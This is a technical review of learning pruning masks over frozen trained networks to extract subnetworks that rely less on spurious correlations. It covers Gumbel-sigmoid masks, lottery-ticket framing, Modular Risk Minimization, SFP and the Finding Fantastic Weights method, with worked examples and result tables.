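# Learned pruning masks that extract subnetworks free of spurious correlations from trained networks

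## Shortcuts, groups and how a pruning mask is learned

A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a feature of the input that predicts the label in a model's training data but has no lasting connection with it. A neural network trained on such data usually learns to rely on the shortcut, and its accuracy falls where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Most remedies rebalance the data or retrain the network. Since 2021, researchers have also tried leaving the trained weights unchanged and learning a pruning mask, a set of on/off switches that removes some of the weights or units. The aim is for the remaining subnetwork to classify correctly even when the shortcut points to the wrong label.

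### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

The standard example comes from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no attributes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a classifier on it to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is irrelevant to that task but helps predict the answer in the training photographs, because blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 images (0.85%). An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, was right on 94.8% of the test photographs on average, but on only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which follows the same setup, reports the failure among the blond men. The network of Sagawa and colleagues was 99.9% accurate on its training photographs even for its worst group, so the problem showed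 up only on new photographs.

This report uses the following terms throughout. The target label is what the network should predict (hair colour). The bias attribute is the shortcut feature (gender), and a bias label records its value for one sample. A group is all samples with the same target label and bias label, so CelebA has four groups. A sample is bias-aligned if the shortcut gives the right answer, as with blond women and dark-haired men, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one, as with blond men and dark-haired women. The bias rate ρ is the share of training samples that are bias-aligned. Some papers report the complement instead. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists "bias ratios" of 0.5% to 5%, which correspond to bias rates of 0.995 down to 0.95. The vanilla model is the network after ordinary training, before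 any correction.

These terms fit CelebA a little awkwardly. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that dark hair is common in both genders and that the gender imbalance is among blond people. Dark-haired women are bias-conflicting by definition, but they are also common, so a single bias rate for the whole dataset doesn't show where the difficulty is.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, give a formal criterion for when a network counts as biased. It uses mutual information, $\mathcal{I}$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and equals zero when the two are independent. Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the network's prediction and $B$ the bias label, all on test data where the shortcut no longer works. A biased network typically has

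$$\mathcal{I}(\hat{Y}, B) \gg \mathcal{I}(Y, B).$$

If the label and the bias attribute are independent in the test data, the right-hand side is zero, and any information about gender in the predictions is absent from the true labels.

In practice, papers report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model handles worst, or unbiased accuracy, which is either accuracy on a test set where label and bias attribute are uncorrelated or the equally weighted average of the group accuracies. The two can differ widely. A model with 95% on three of CelebA's groups and 41% on the fourth would have an unbiased accuracy of 81.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 41%. The 76.5% that De Moura Matos and colleagues give for their vanilla CelebA model is therefore compatible with the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues give for theirs, since both the networks and the measures differ. Plain average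 accuracy hides rare groups almost completely. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group by its share of the training data, and with those weights a model could misclassify every blond man in CelebA and lose less than one percentage point.

Four test sets recur in the literature on masks, all of them in the experiments of De Moura Matos and colleagues.

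| Test set | Task | Shortcut | Bias rate in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased MNIST | Name a handwritten digit | Background colour, with one predominant colour per digit | 0.99 to 0.999 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | Name the object in a small picture (ten classes) | Type of image corruption, such as fog or altered contrast | 0.95 to 0.995 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | Fixed by the photographs |
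| Multi-Color MNIST | Name a handwritten digit | Two background colours, one on the left and one on the right | 0.99 (left), 0.95 (right) |

In the three synthetic sets, the experimenter chooses ρ for training and lowers it to 0.1 for testing. With ten classes, 0.1 is the chance level, so a network that relied only on background colour would score 10% on Biased MNIST. Multi-Color MNIST tests for a known problem with multiple shortcuts, where suppressing one can increase reliance on another.

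### A mask over frozen weights

The trained network is a function $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the vector of its $N$ trained weights. A mask is a vector $m \in \{0,1\}^N$, and the masked network is $f(x; m \odot w)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight keeps its trained value if its mask entry is 1 and is set to 0 otherwise. The search for a mask adjusts only $m$. It may minimise the ordinary classification loss or a loss that penalises use of the shortcut. Methods differ mainly in this loss and the data used to compute it, and they learn the mask entries in largely the same way.

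There are too many possible masks to find a good one by trial and error. The ResNet-18 that De Moura Matos and colleagues use for CelebA has 11,177,538 weights, hence 2 to the power of 11,177,538 possible masks. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This can't be applied directly to a mask, because each switch is either on or off. Giving each switch a real-valued score, and turning the switch on when the score is at least zero, doesn't solve the problem on its own. A small change in the score almost never flips the switch, so the loss stays the same and the derivative is zero (exactly at the threshold, it is undefined). Gradient descent would therefore leave every score at its starting value.

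*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), which examines whether networks contain separable parts for separate functions, restricts the switches to 0 and 1. Continuous masks, whose switches can take any value, can scale weights arbitrarily and so may change the function that the network computes. The search then becomes a form of finetuning, and its result gives little evidence of what the network originally contained.

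### Getting a gradient through an on/off choice

The solution of Csordás and colleagues is to make the switches random while the search runs. Weight $i$ gets a logit $l_i$, a real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$ converts it into the probability of keeping the weight. Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9. The expected loss changes smoothly with these probabilities, so a useful gradient now exists; the remaining job is to estimate it from samples. An ordinary coin flip would block the derivative again. The Gumbel-sigmoid trick gets round this by drawing the noise separately and combining it with the logit:

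$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log\left(\log U_1 / \log U_2\right)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau > 0$ controls how close $s_i$ tends to be to 0 or 1. For fixed $U_1$ and $U_2$, $s_i$ is a smooth function of $l_i$.

A second step rounds $s_i$ to a genuine switch:

$$b_i = \left[\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5) - s_i\right]_{\text{stop}} + s_i$$

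The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that differentiation treats the bracket as a constant. The two copies of $s_i$ cancel when the network computes its output, so $b_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, but only the last $s_i$ contributes to the gradient. This method is called a straight-through estimator.

Suppose a weight is at its starting probability of 0.9, so $l_i = 2.197$, and the random draws are $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.9$. The noise term is then 2.436. At temperature 1, this gives $s_i$ = 0.44, so the switch is off for this step. The slope of $s_i$ with respect to the logit is 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.25, so the logit receives an update even though the switch is binary. Csordás and colleagues prove that the switch is on with probability exactly $\sigma(l_i)$, and this holds at any temperature.

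The masked weight is $w'_i = b_i w_i$. By the chain rule the signal that reaches the logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w'_i} \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{\tau}.$$

The first two factors estimate how the loss $L$ responds as weight $i$ enters the network. If the weight raises the loss, its logit goes down and it becomes less likely to be kept. The estimate is inexact because the rounding step uses a made-up slope. Csordás and colleagues argue that the errors do not build up, because each gradient path crosses at most one such step. They also reduce noise by sampling four to eight masks per batch.

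The task loss alone does not remove useless weights, because a weight's logit gets no gradient if the loss is the same with and without that weight. Csordás and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, to the loss, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. The derivative of the penalty is $\alpha$ for every logit, so each logit decreases unless the task loss counteracts the penalty. When the search ends, they keep the weights with $\sigma(l_i) > 0.5$ and drop the rest. To check stability, they trained pairs of masks for the same target, a pair of image classes, on the same small network. The weights kept by both masks came to 93% of the weights kept by at least one.

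Park and colleagues instead penalise the absolute value of each logit. As written, this penalty pulls logits towards zero from both sides, where the keep-probability is one half. Zero is also the pruning threshold, so the penalty doesn't push logits across it, and the rest of the loss has to determine which weights are kept and which are pruned.

BISE, the method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, uses deterministic switches instead of random ones. Unit $i$ has a score $m_i$ and stays on if $\sigma(m_i/\tau) \geq 0.5$, with a straight-through estimator to get past the threshold's zero derivative. All scores start at zero, which counts as on, so the search begins from the intact vanilla model. The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and is gradually lowered, or annealed, by halving it every ten epochs (passes through the training data) until it falls below 0.001, which takes ten halvings. Annealing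 never directly changes which units are on, because a unit with $m_i \geq 0$ is on at any temperature. But as $\tau$ shrinks, the sigmoid becomes steep around zero and flat everywhere else, so scores far from zero stop changing while scores near zero get large updates in either direction.

*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate whose output does change with annealing. The gate is 1 for a score of zero or more and $2\sigma(m_i/\tau)$ for a negative score. A score of −0.1 multiplies its weight by 0.95 at temperature 1, by 0.54 at temperature 0.1, and by about 0.0001 at temperature 0.01. Early in the search, the gate is a soft multiplier of the kind Csordás and colleagues avoided, though it can only shrink a weight, not enlarge it or reverse its sign. By the end, it acts as an on/off switch. Neither this objective nor BISE's has a term that rewards sparsity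 itself, so how much of the network is removed is a by-product of the other terms.

### Single weights or whole units

Unstructured pruning gives each weight its own switch, while structured pruning uses one switch for a whole neuron, filter (a small pattern detector in an image network) or attention head (a component of language models that relates words to one another). BISE, which uses structured pruning, trains only 3,840 switches for a network with 11.2 million weights on CelebA, and 240 for a network with 531,210 weights on Biased MNIST. Structured masks also make the network faster on ordinary hardware because they remove whole rows of the calculation. The scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning usually save time only with special support.

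A structured mask must keep or remove a whole unit, even if that unit carries information about both hair colour and gender. Nahon and colleagues make this argument about the layer that feeds the final classifier. Information about the bias may be spread over many of its dimensions, so switching off some of its outputs is unlikely to separate the bias from the target unless training has already kept the two apart. Csordás and colleagues mask single weights for a related reason. They compare units to wires that transmit information, and two functions can share a wire even when different weights compute them. However, a search over a few hundred switches has far less room to fit chance patterns in the data than a search over millions. Which consideration matters more has to be tested, and the answer probably depends on the network.

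Sparsity here means the share of weights or units that a mask removes, but definitions vary. De Moura Matos and colleagues count pruned parameters for their image networks, but for a text classifier they count only the pruned neurons in certain layers. In older work, sparsity can mean the share of weights that remain.

### Lottery tickets, and two different claims about subnetworks

That reversed usage occurs in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), from which this literature takes much of its language. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork which, when trained on its own from its original starting values, matches the full network's test accuracy after at most the same number of training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Suppose the full network with starting weights $\theta_0$ reaches its lowest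 validation loss at step $j$ with test accuracy $a$. The hypothesis is that there is a mask $m$, keeping far fewer weights than the full network has, for which the network that starts from $m \odot \theta_0$ reaches its own lowest validation loss at step $j' \leq j$ with accuracy $a' \geq a$.

Their procedure for finding a ticket has four steps:

1. Initialise the network at random and record the starting weights.
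2. Train it.
3. Remove a percentage of the weights, choosing those with the smallest magnitude.
4. Reset the survivors to their recorded starting values and train again.

Repeating this over several rounds produced winning tickets at 10–20% of the original size or less on small image-classification tasks. The main control kept the mask but used new random starting values. In a small digit-recognition network pruned to 21% of its weights, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the re-randomised version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The result therefore depended on the starting values as well as the structure.

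This is a claim about trainability. It concerns what a subnetwork can become after training, and it is silent about what the trained weights already do. The central claim about shortcuts is different. It takes the trained weights $w$, applies a mask, and evaluates $f(x; m \odot w)$ with no further training at all. A subnetwork in this condition is an as-is subnetwork. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, carried the lottery vocabulary over with the term "functional lottery ticket", for a subnetwork that does better than the full network on data unlike the training data. (There is also a strong version of the original hypothesis, reviewed in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), on which a large enough random network contains a good subnetwork with no training whatever.)

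Mixing up the as-is claim and the retraining claim makes results look more comparable than they are. Nahon and colleagues evaluate their subnetworks without further training. Park and colleagues continue training the surviving weights after pruning, starting from their trained values rather than their initial ones. De Moura Matos and colleagues do both and report the figures separately. Only the as-is figure helps show whether the vanilla model already contained a usable subnetwork, because if a subnetwork is accurate only after finetuning, the accuracy may come from the new training, which in these methods also gives extra weight to bias-conflicting samples.

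### Three shortcuts and one reliable feature

Biased data provides little evidence that a mask search should remove a shortcut. An invented example, simplified from the linear model that Park and colleagues analyse, illustrates this. The label and each of four input features are either +1 or −1. One feature is reliable and always equals the label. The other three are shortcuts, and each agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. Training has given the reliable feature a weight of 1 and each shortcut a weight of 1.5, and the model predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

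When at least two shortcuts agree with the label, the answer is right. When only one does, the shortcuts contribute a net 1.5 in the wrong direction against 1 in the right direction, and the model errs. It errs by more when none agrees. On training data this happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or 0.725% of the time. On data where the shortcuts are random, it happens 50% of the time. The other masks compare as follows.

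| Features kept | Error on training data | Error when shortcuts are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.725% | 50% |
| Reliable feature and two shortcuts | 0.25% | 25% |
| Reliable feature and one shortcut | 5% | 50% |
| Reliable feature only | 0% | 0% |
| Three shortcuts only | 0.725% | 50% |

The best mask removes all three shortcuts and makes no errors on either kind of data. But its training accuracy is only 0.725 percentage points higher than the full model's, so about 7 training samples per 1,000 provide the evidence for pruning. The last row shows that removing the reliable feature doesn't reduce training accuracy, because the three shortcuts already outweigh it whenever most of them are wrong. A search for a smaller network with the same training accuracy could therefore remove the one feature worth keeping. Training error also doesn't fall steadily as shortcuts are removed.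 Removing the second raises it from 0.25% to 5%, and removing the third brings it to zero.

Mask searches also do not minimise the error rate directly. They usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises unconfident answers as well as wrong ones. With the weights above, average cross-entropy on the training data is about 0.02 for the full model and 0.31 for the model with only the reliable feature. The shortcuts make the many easy answers more confident, and that outweighs the few mistakes. By this measure the training data argue for keeping them. (The result depends on the scale of the weights. Multiply all four by ten and the order reverses.)

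Unlike a model with four weights, a large network can memorise its exceptions. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified 99.9% of the training photographs in its worst group but misclassified most new photographs from that group. Such a network has almost no loss on the bias-conflicting training samples, so even those 7 samples per 1,000 may contribute almost nothing at the start of a mask search on the same data.

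## The 2021 finding that biased networks contain less biased subnetworks

Learning the mask on data in which the shortcut no longer works is one way around this shortage of evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 and concluded that even strongly biased networks contain unbiased subnetworks. They also proposed Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), a method that searches for such subnetworks using only the biased training data. Most of the accuracies they report come from subnetworks that were trained a second time, so the experiments provide only limited evidence about the original trained weights.

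### Assumptions about the data

Zhang and colleagues assume that two kinds of hidden variable produce every input, $x = G(z_{\text{inv}}, z_{\text{sp}})$. The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ have the same relation to the label in every environment (a batch of data collected under particular conditions), while the relation between the spurious features $z_{\text{sp}}$ and the label changes between environments. For a digit on a coloured background, the digit's shape is invariant and the colour is spurious. They also assume that inverse maps exist, so a network could in principle recover both kinds of feature from the input.

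Zhang and colleagues also assume what they call realizability, meaning that the invariant features contain all the information about the label. This rules out a well-known test from the paper that introduced invariant risk minimization, in which 25% of the labels are flipped at random and colour predicts the label better than shape does. With two classes, a classifier that reads shape perfectly is then right on only 75% of the training data, and one that reads colour does better. A mask search guided by training accuracy would therefore tend to keep colour. Under realizability, a network that uses only shape can classify every training image correctly, so keeping colour brings no gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give this assumption as one reason for their method's success.

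### Why a sparse classifier can win

The motivation is a proposition about linear classifiers with binary labels and binary features. With enough spurious features, a sparse classifier and an ordinary dense one perform about equally well on data like the training data, but the sparse one does better when the distribution changes.

A vote among 101 features illustrates the reason. One feature is invariant and always votes for the right label. The other 100 are shortcuts, each of which votes correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. The dense classifier gives every feature one vote, and it errs only if at most 49 shortcuts vote correctly. For $D$ shortcuts that are each right with probability $p > 1/2$, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) limits the error to

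$$e^{-2D(p - 1/2)^2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $D$ grows. Here the dense classifier errs on fewer than one training sample in 1,000. The sparse classifier, which listens only to the invariant feature, never errs. On training data the two are practically indistinguishable. If the shortcuts then become random, the dense classifier is wrong 46% of the time and the sparse one is still never wrong.

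Ordinary training nevertheless favours the dense classifier, because cross-entropy loss is lower when margins are larger. If both weight vectors have length 1, the dense classifier's average margin (its score in favour of the right label) is about 4.1, against 1 for the sparse classifier. A penalty on the number of weights favours the sparse classifier, which needs only one weight where the dense classifier uses 101.

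This argument holds only if the shortcut takes up more of the network than the real feature does. In the vote, this is true by construction. But a network might need fewer weights to detect a red background than to recognise a handwritten 3, in which case a sparsity penalty would favour the colour. The linear result is a reason to try sparse masks, but it doesn't show what a sparsity penalty will remove from a deep network.

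### Isolating a digit module

Zhang and colleagues built a ten-class dataset, FullColoredMNIST, in which each digit has a fixed partner colour. A bias coefficient sets the share of images that must have the partner colour as background, and the remaining images get a random colour. The two training environments have different coefficients, and the test environment has a coefficient of zero. Because the random colour can also be the partner colour, with ten colours a coefficient $c$ gives a bias rate of $\rho = c + (1-c)/10$.

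They studied networks trained in four ways. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. The other three use the knowledge of which environment each sample came from:

- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a predictor that is optimal in all training environments at once.
- Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments.
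- Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO, or DRO) minimises the loss where the model does worst.

To probe a trained network, Zhang and colleagues froze its weights and learned a mask with the Gumbel-sigmoid method, using labelled images from the test distribution. Colour carries no information about the digit in those images, so keeping weights that serve only to read colour does not lower the classification loss. The weights that the mask keeps form the "digit module". They report that such modules exist inside biased networks and plot the modules' accuracies as curves.

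The ERM network had already learned something about digits from this dataset before it was masked. It classified 57.75% of the test images correctly, far above chance. It was still biased, since the same kind of network reached 99.03% when trained on unbiased data.

### The functional lottery ticket hypothesis and the oracle

The next experiment tests whether the structure of such a module would have helped during training. Zhang and colleagues define the functional lottery ticket hypothesis as the claim that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork which, trained in isolation, performs better out of distribution than the full network trained for the same number of iterations. That is, for an initialisation $w_0$, there is a mask $m$ such that training from $m \odot w_0$ on the biased data gives better test accuracy than training from $w_0$. In the original lottery ticket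 hypothesis, the subnetwork only has to match the full network's test accuracy.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers used what they call an oracle. They trained the full network with ERM and split the test-distribution data into two parts. They learned the mask on one part, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, trained the subnetwork on the biased training data and evaluated it on the other part. The subnetwork beat the full network by a large margin on the test distribution and matched it on data like the training data.

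The oracle mask's result depended on which weights it removed, as well as how many. A smaller network has less capacity to memorise exceptions, so removing any weights might have made the network rely less on a shortcut. To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew two kinds of random mask, one with the oracle's overall sparsity and one that also matched its sparsity in each layer. Both stayed under 60%, little better than the full network, and the gap to the oracle persisted at every sparsity level tried.

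The comparison with the full network is less fair, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the oracle uses labelled data from the test distribution and the full network doesn't. A baseline with the same access, such as the full network finetuned on the first part of the test data, would have been harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues use the oracle to show that structure matters and don't propose it as a method.

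### Modular Risk Minimization

MRM replaces the oracle's data with the training data:

1. Record the initialisation $w_0$ and train the full network for $N_1$ steps with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. Freeze the trained weights and learn a mask on the same training data for $N_2$ steps, with the cross-entropy loss and the same sparsity penalty as Csordás and colleagues.
3. Put the weights that the mask keeps back to their values in $w_0$, fix all others at zero and train again for $N_1$ steps.

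These steps do not use the bias attribute or the environments. Only the sparsity penalty and any bias-conflicting samples in the training data discourage reliance on the shortcut. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the IRM, REx or DRO loss produces the variants ModIRM, ModREx and ModDRO, which do use the environments.

Besides the digits, Zhang and colleagues tested two datasets made by pasting ten kinds of object, cut from photographs, onto new backgrounds. ColoredObject uses plain colours, with bias coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 in training. SceneObject uses photographs of scenery, with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.7. The table gives accuracy (%) in the test environment, where backgrounds are random.

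| Training method | FullColoredMNIST | ColoredObject | SceneObject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 57.75 | 43.74 | 37.29 |
| MRM | 72.98 | 54.85 | 39.44 |
| IRM | 59.30 | 45.40 | 37.19 |
| ModIRM | 70.86 | 52.35 | 39.14 |
| REx | 75.61 | 47.20 | 38.84 |
| ModREx | 82.06 | 55.51 | 41.04 |
| DRO | 78.25 | 51.95 | 36.34 |
| ModDRO | 85.53 | 55.20 | 39.14 |
| ERM on unbiased data | 99.03 | 72.37 | 56.46 |

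Every masked version beats its unmasked counterpart. On the digits, MRM gains 15 points over ERM and, according to Zhang and colleagues, comes very close to the oracle. The oracle is therefore also near 73%, about 26 points below a network trained on unbiased data. These subnetworks are better described as "less biased" than "unbiased", since MRM closes 37% of the gap between ERM and unbiased training on FullColoredMNIST, 39% on ColoredObject and 11% on SceneObject. The SceneObject gain of 2.15 points is smaller than the reported spread of the ERM result, ±2.74. On the digits, REx and DRO also outperform MRM without a mask, though they require the environments to be known.

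On ColoredObject, MRM also raised accuracy on the training data, from 87.56% to 94.01%. The full network had evidently not finished fitting its training set, so some of the 11-point gain on the test data may come from better training in general rather than from less use of the background colour.

Bias-conflicting samples were also plentiful. The coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to bias rates of 0.82 and 0.64, so if the two environments are equally large, about 27% of the ColoredObject training images contradict the shortcut. The figure is 18% for SceneObject and at most 5% in the Corrupted-CIFAR10 experiments described earlier. A mask search that works when a quarter of the images contradict the shortcut may not work when only a hundredth do. Park and colleagues later argued on theoretical grounds that the search needs a balance of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples.

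### New starting values and new colours

In the first of two ablations on the digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the masks but gave the subnetworks new random starting values before training them. Both the oracle and the MRM subnetworks fell back to roughly the accuracy of the full ERM network. The paper's title asks whether structure can be the key to generalisation, and this ablation shows that structure alone is not enough. The mask works only with the starting values from which the full network was trained. This makes sense because the search chose weights based on what they had become after training from those values.

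The second ablation changed which colour went with which digit before the subnetwork was trained. If the mask had only cut the paths linking particular colours to particular digits, such as red to 1, the new pairing would have given the shortcut new paths, and the advantage should have disappeared. MRM's accuracy fell only a little, so the mask seems to hinder the use of background colour more generally. In their presentation of the work, Zhang and colleagues describe the learned structure as invariant to any spurious colour relationship, but this claim is too strong because accuracy did fall slightly. The ablation also tested only background colour, so it doesn't show whether the mask hinders other kinds of shortcut.

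### Retrained tickets and the missing case

The experiments produce three kinds of subnetwork.

| Subnetwork | Data used to learn the mask | Weights when evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit module | Test distribution | As trained on the biased data |
| Oracle ticket | Test distribution | Reset, then retrained on the biased data |
| MRM ticket | Biased training data | Reset, then retrained on the biased data |

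The digit module is an as-is subnetwork, and it supports the claim that a biased network contains a less biased one. But finding it required labelled data in which the shortcut doesn't work, and anyone with such data could also use it to retrain the network. The MRM ticket needs no such data, but its accuracy comes from retrained weights rather than those of the original trained network. It shows that a mask learned from biased data can improve a second training run.

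The main results of Zhang and colleagues don't include the accuracy of a subnetwork made by applying a mask learned from biased data to the trained weights, without retraining. MRM produces this subnetwork at the end of step 2, but step 3 discards its weights. Measuring its accuracy between the two steps would have tested whether biased data is enough to find a subnetwork that is debiased without retraining. That accuracy can't be inferred from the retrained accuracy, because a mask might remove enough connections to make colour harder to learn the second time while the surviving trained weights still rely on colour.

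*Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a case in which MRM fails. Each training image had two parts, one containing the real feature and the other a spurious feature that predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on these images learned to ignore the real feature, and the subnetworks that MRM found did no better than random guessing once the spurious feature was randomised. The paper concludes that such networks contain no unbiased subnetwork, and that MRM can work only if the spurious feature is less than perfectly predictive, for example 90% predictive.

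If the shortcut is right on every training sample, there are no bias-conflicting samples, and a search on the training data can't distinguish the real feature from the shortcut. MRM would therefore fail whether or not a good subnetwork existed, so its failure doesn't show that there is none. An oracle search on the same network would be a more direct test. The explanation in *Agree to Disagree* is still plausible, since a network that never needed a feature may not have learned it.

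### Learning the structure and the weights together

Later methods in this line drop the separate mask search and shape the network while it trains. In *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) object that MRM's sparsity penalty applies equally to all samples, whether or not they contain the shortcut. They note that Zhang and colleagues concede that sparse weights are not the same as sparse use of spurious features. They also state that MRM searches with data from outside the training distribution, but this is true only of the oracle.

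Their method, SFP, relies on the fact that networks fit bias-aligned samples faster. In each iteration it compares a sample's loss with a threshold. A sample below the threshold is probably one that the network gets right by the shortcut, and SFP adds a penalty on the size of that sample's internal activations. Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *SFP*, the 2024 version of the work, write the objective as

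$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x) \; + \; \eta \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{\text{low}}} \lVert f^{l}(x) \rVert_1,$$

where $X_{\text{low}}$ is the set of samples below the threshold, $f^l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. Parts of the network that respond mainly to the shortcut shrink, and the method prunes the weakest directions.

Wang and colleagues say that SFP needs neither prior causal assumptions nor full exposure to out-of-distribution data. But its users have to know or guess the approximate bias rate, because they derive the threshold from the shares of samples with and without the spurious feature, and the algorithm in the 2022 version takes both shares as inputs.

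They also reran MRM, using coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6 for the digits and the same coefficients as Zhang and colleagues for the two object sets. These are the test accuracies (%).

| Dataset | ERM | MRM | SFP | ERM on unbiased data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FullColoredMNIST | 62.20 | 80.95 | 84.29 | 94.04 |
| ColoredObject | 59.19 | 60.65 | 61.01 | 75.78 |
| SceneObject | 27.40 | 26.74 | 28.41 | 45.51 |

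MRM's gain on the digits is still large in this rerun, but its gain on ColoredObject drops from 11 points to 1.5. The rerun's ERM network had reached 99.99% accuracy on its training data, which fits the suspicion that much of the original gain came from comparison with an undertrained baseline, although other differences between the two set-ups could also explain the drop. On SceneObject, MRM does slightly worse than ERM, and adding it to DRO lowers accuracy from 31.31% to 29.38%. SFP does better than MRM in every comparison, but it improves on ERM by less than two points on the two object sets.

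Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, train a Gumbel-sigmoid mask and the weights at the same time and add two penalties on the mask. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of keeping connection $i$, and let the inner sums run over the outgoing connections of one neuron. The penalties, each added up over all neurons, are

$$S_1 = \sum_{\text{neurons}} \Big(\sum_i \pi_i\Big)^2, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{\text{neurons}} \sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i^2}.$$

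$S_1$ and $S_2$ have opposite effects. Suppose a layer keeps four connections with certainty. If all four leave the same neuron, $S_1$ is 16 and $S_2$ is 2. If they leave four different neurons, both are 4. So $S_1$ favours spreading connections over many neurons, which should make each neuron specialise, while $S_2$ favours keeping a few heavily used neurons and removing the rest. Ashok and colleagues hypothesise that the heavily used neurons are the ones useful in every training environment.

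However, neither penalty uses the environments. A neuron that detects background colour could also have many outgoing connections if every class has its own colour. Results on a coloured-digit set whose test data reverses the shortcut are consistent with this doubt. The penalties raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.23% to 38.20% with ordinary training, and from 67.69% to 71.88% with IRM. Switching from ordinary training to IRM raised accuracy far more than adding the penalties did. On rotated digits, where ordinary training already reached 96.5%, the penalties added 0.2 points.

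SFP and the method of Ashok and colleagues change the weights throughout, so the networks they produce are not subnetworks of a vanilla model. Their accuracies therefore can't show whether the ordinarily trained weights already contained a less biased subnetwork.

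## Searching with balanced, labelled data: Finding Fantastic Weights

Finding Fantastic Weights (FFW), a method by Nahon and colleagues, freezes a vanilla model, learns a mask over it and uses the resulting subnetwork without retraining. The practical method of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, retrained its subnetworks. FFW raises accuracy on Biased MNIST and CelebA, sometimes by a wide margin.

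However, FFW learns its masks on a second, balanced set of images rather than on the biased training data. In this set the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and FFW needs the bias label of every image. For Biased MNIST, Nahon and colleagues built two sets of 60,000 images. They trained the vanilla model on the biased set and split the balanced set into 36,000 images for learning the mask, 12,000 for validation and 12,000 for testing. FFW therefore uses even more information than the oracle of Zhang and colleagues, which used target labels from the test distribution but no bias labels.

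### A second classifier that predicts the bias

FFW treats the network as an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. Nahon and colleagues attach a second classifier, the auxiliary head, to the encoder's output. It has as many parameters as the original classifier but predicts the bias attribute. On Biased MNIST, the original classifier predicts the digit and the head predicts the background colour. The head trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and its training signal does not reach the encoder, so the head measures how much colour information the encoder's output contains without adding any.

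The mask search minimises

$$J = \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}) + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(b, \hat{b}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the target task, $b$ is the true bias label, $\hat{b}$ is the head's prediction and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adjusts only the mask. The head goes on learning to predict the colour while the mask removes the weights that carry it.

The head and the penalty come from Tartaglione (2022), in *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, who trained whole networks to keep private attributes out of their features. He estimates the mutual information from a small batch of samples:

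$$\mathcal{I}(b, \hat{b}) = \sum_j \sum_k p(j,k) \log \frac{p(j,k)}{p(j)\,p(k)}.$$

Here $p(j,k)$ is the share of samples with true bias value $j$, multiplied by the average probability that the head assigns to value $k$ on those samples. Using probabilities instead of the head's top prediction makes the expression differentiable.

A simpler penalty would reward the mask for raising the head's cross-entropy loss, but a head can have a high loss because it is reliably wrong. Suppose two colours are equally common and the head always gives the right one the same probability.

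| Probability given to the right colour | Cross-entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.92 |

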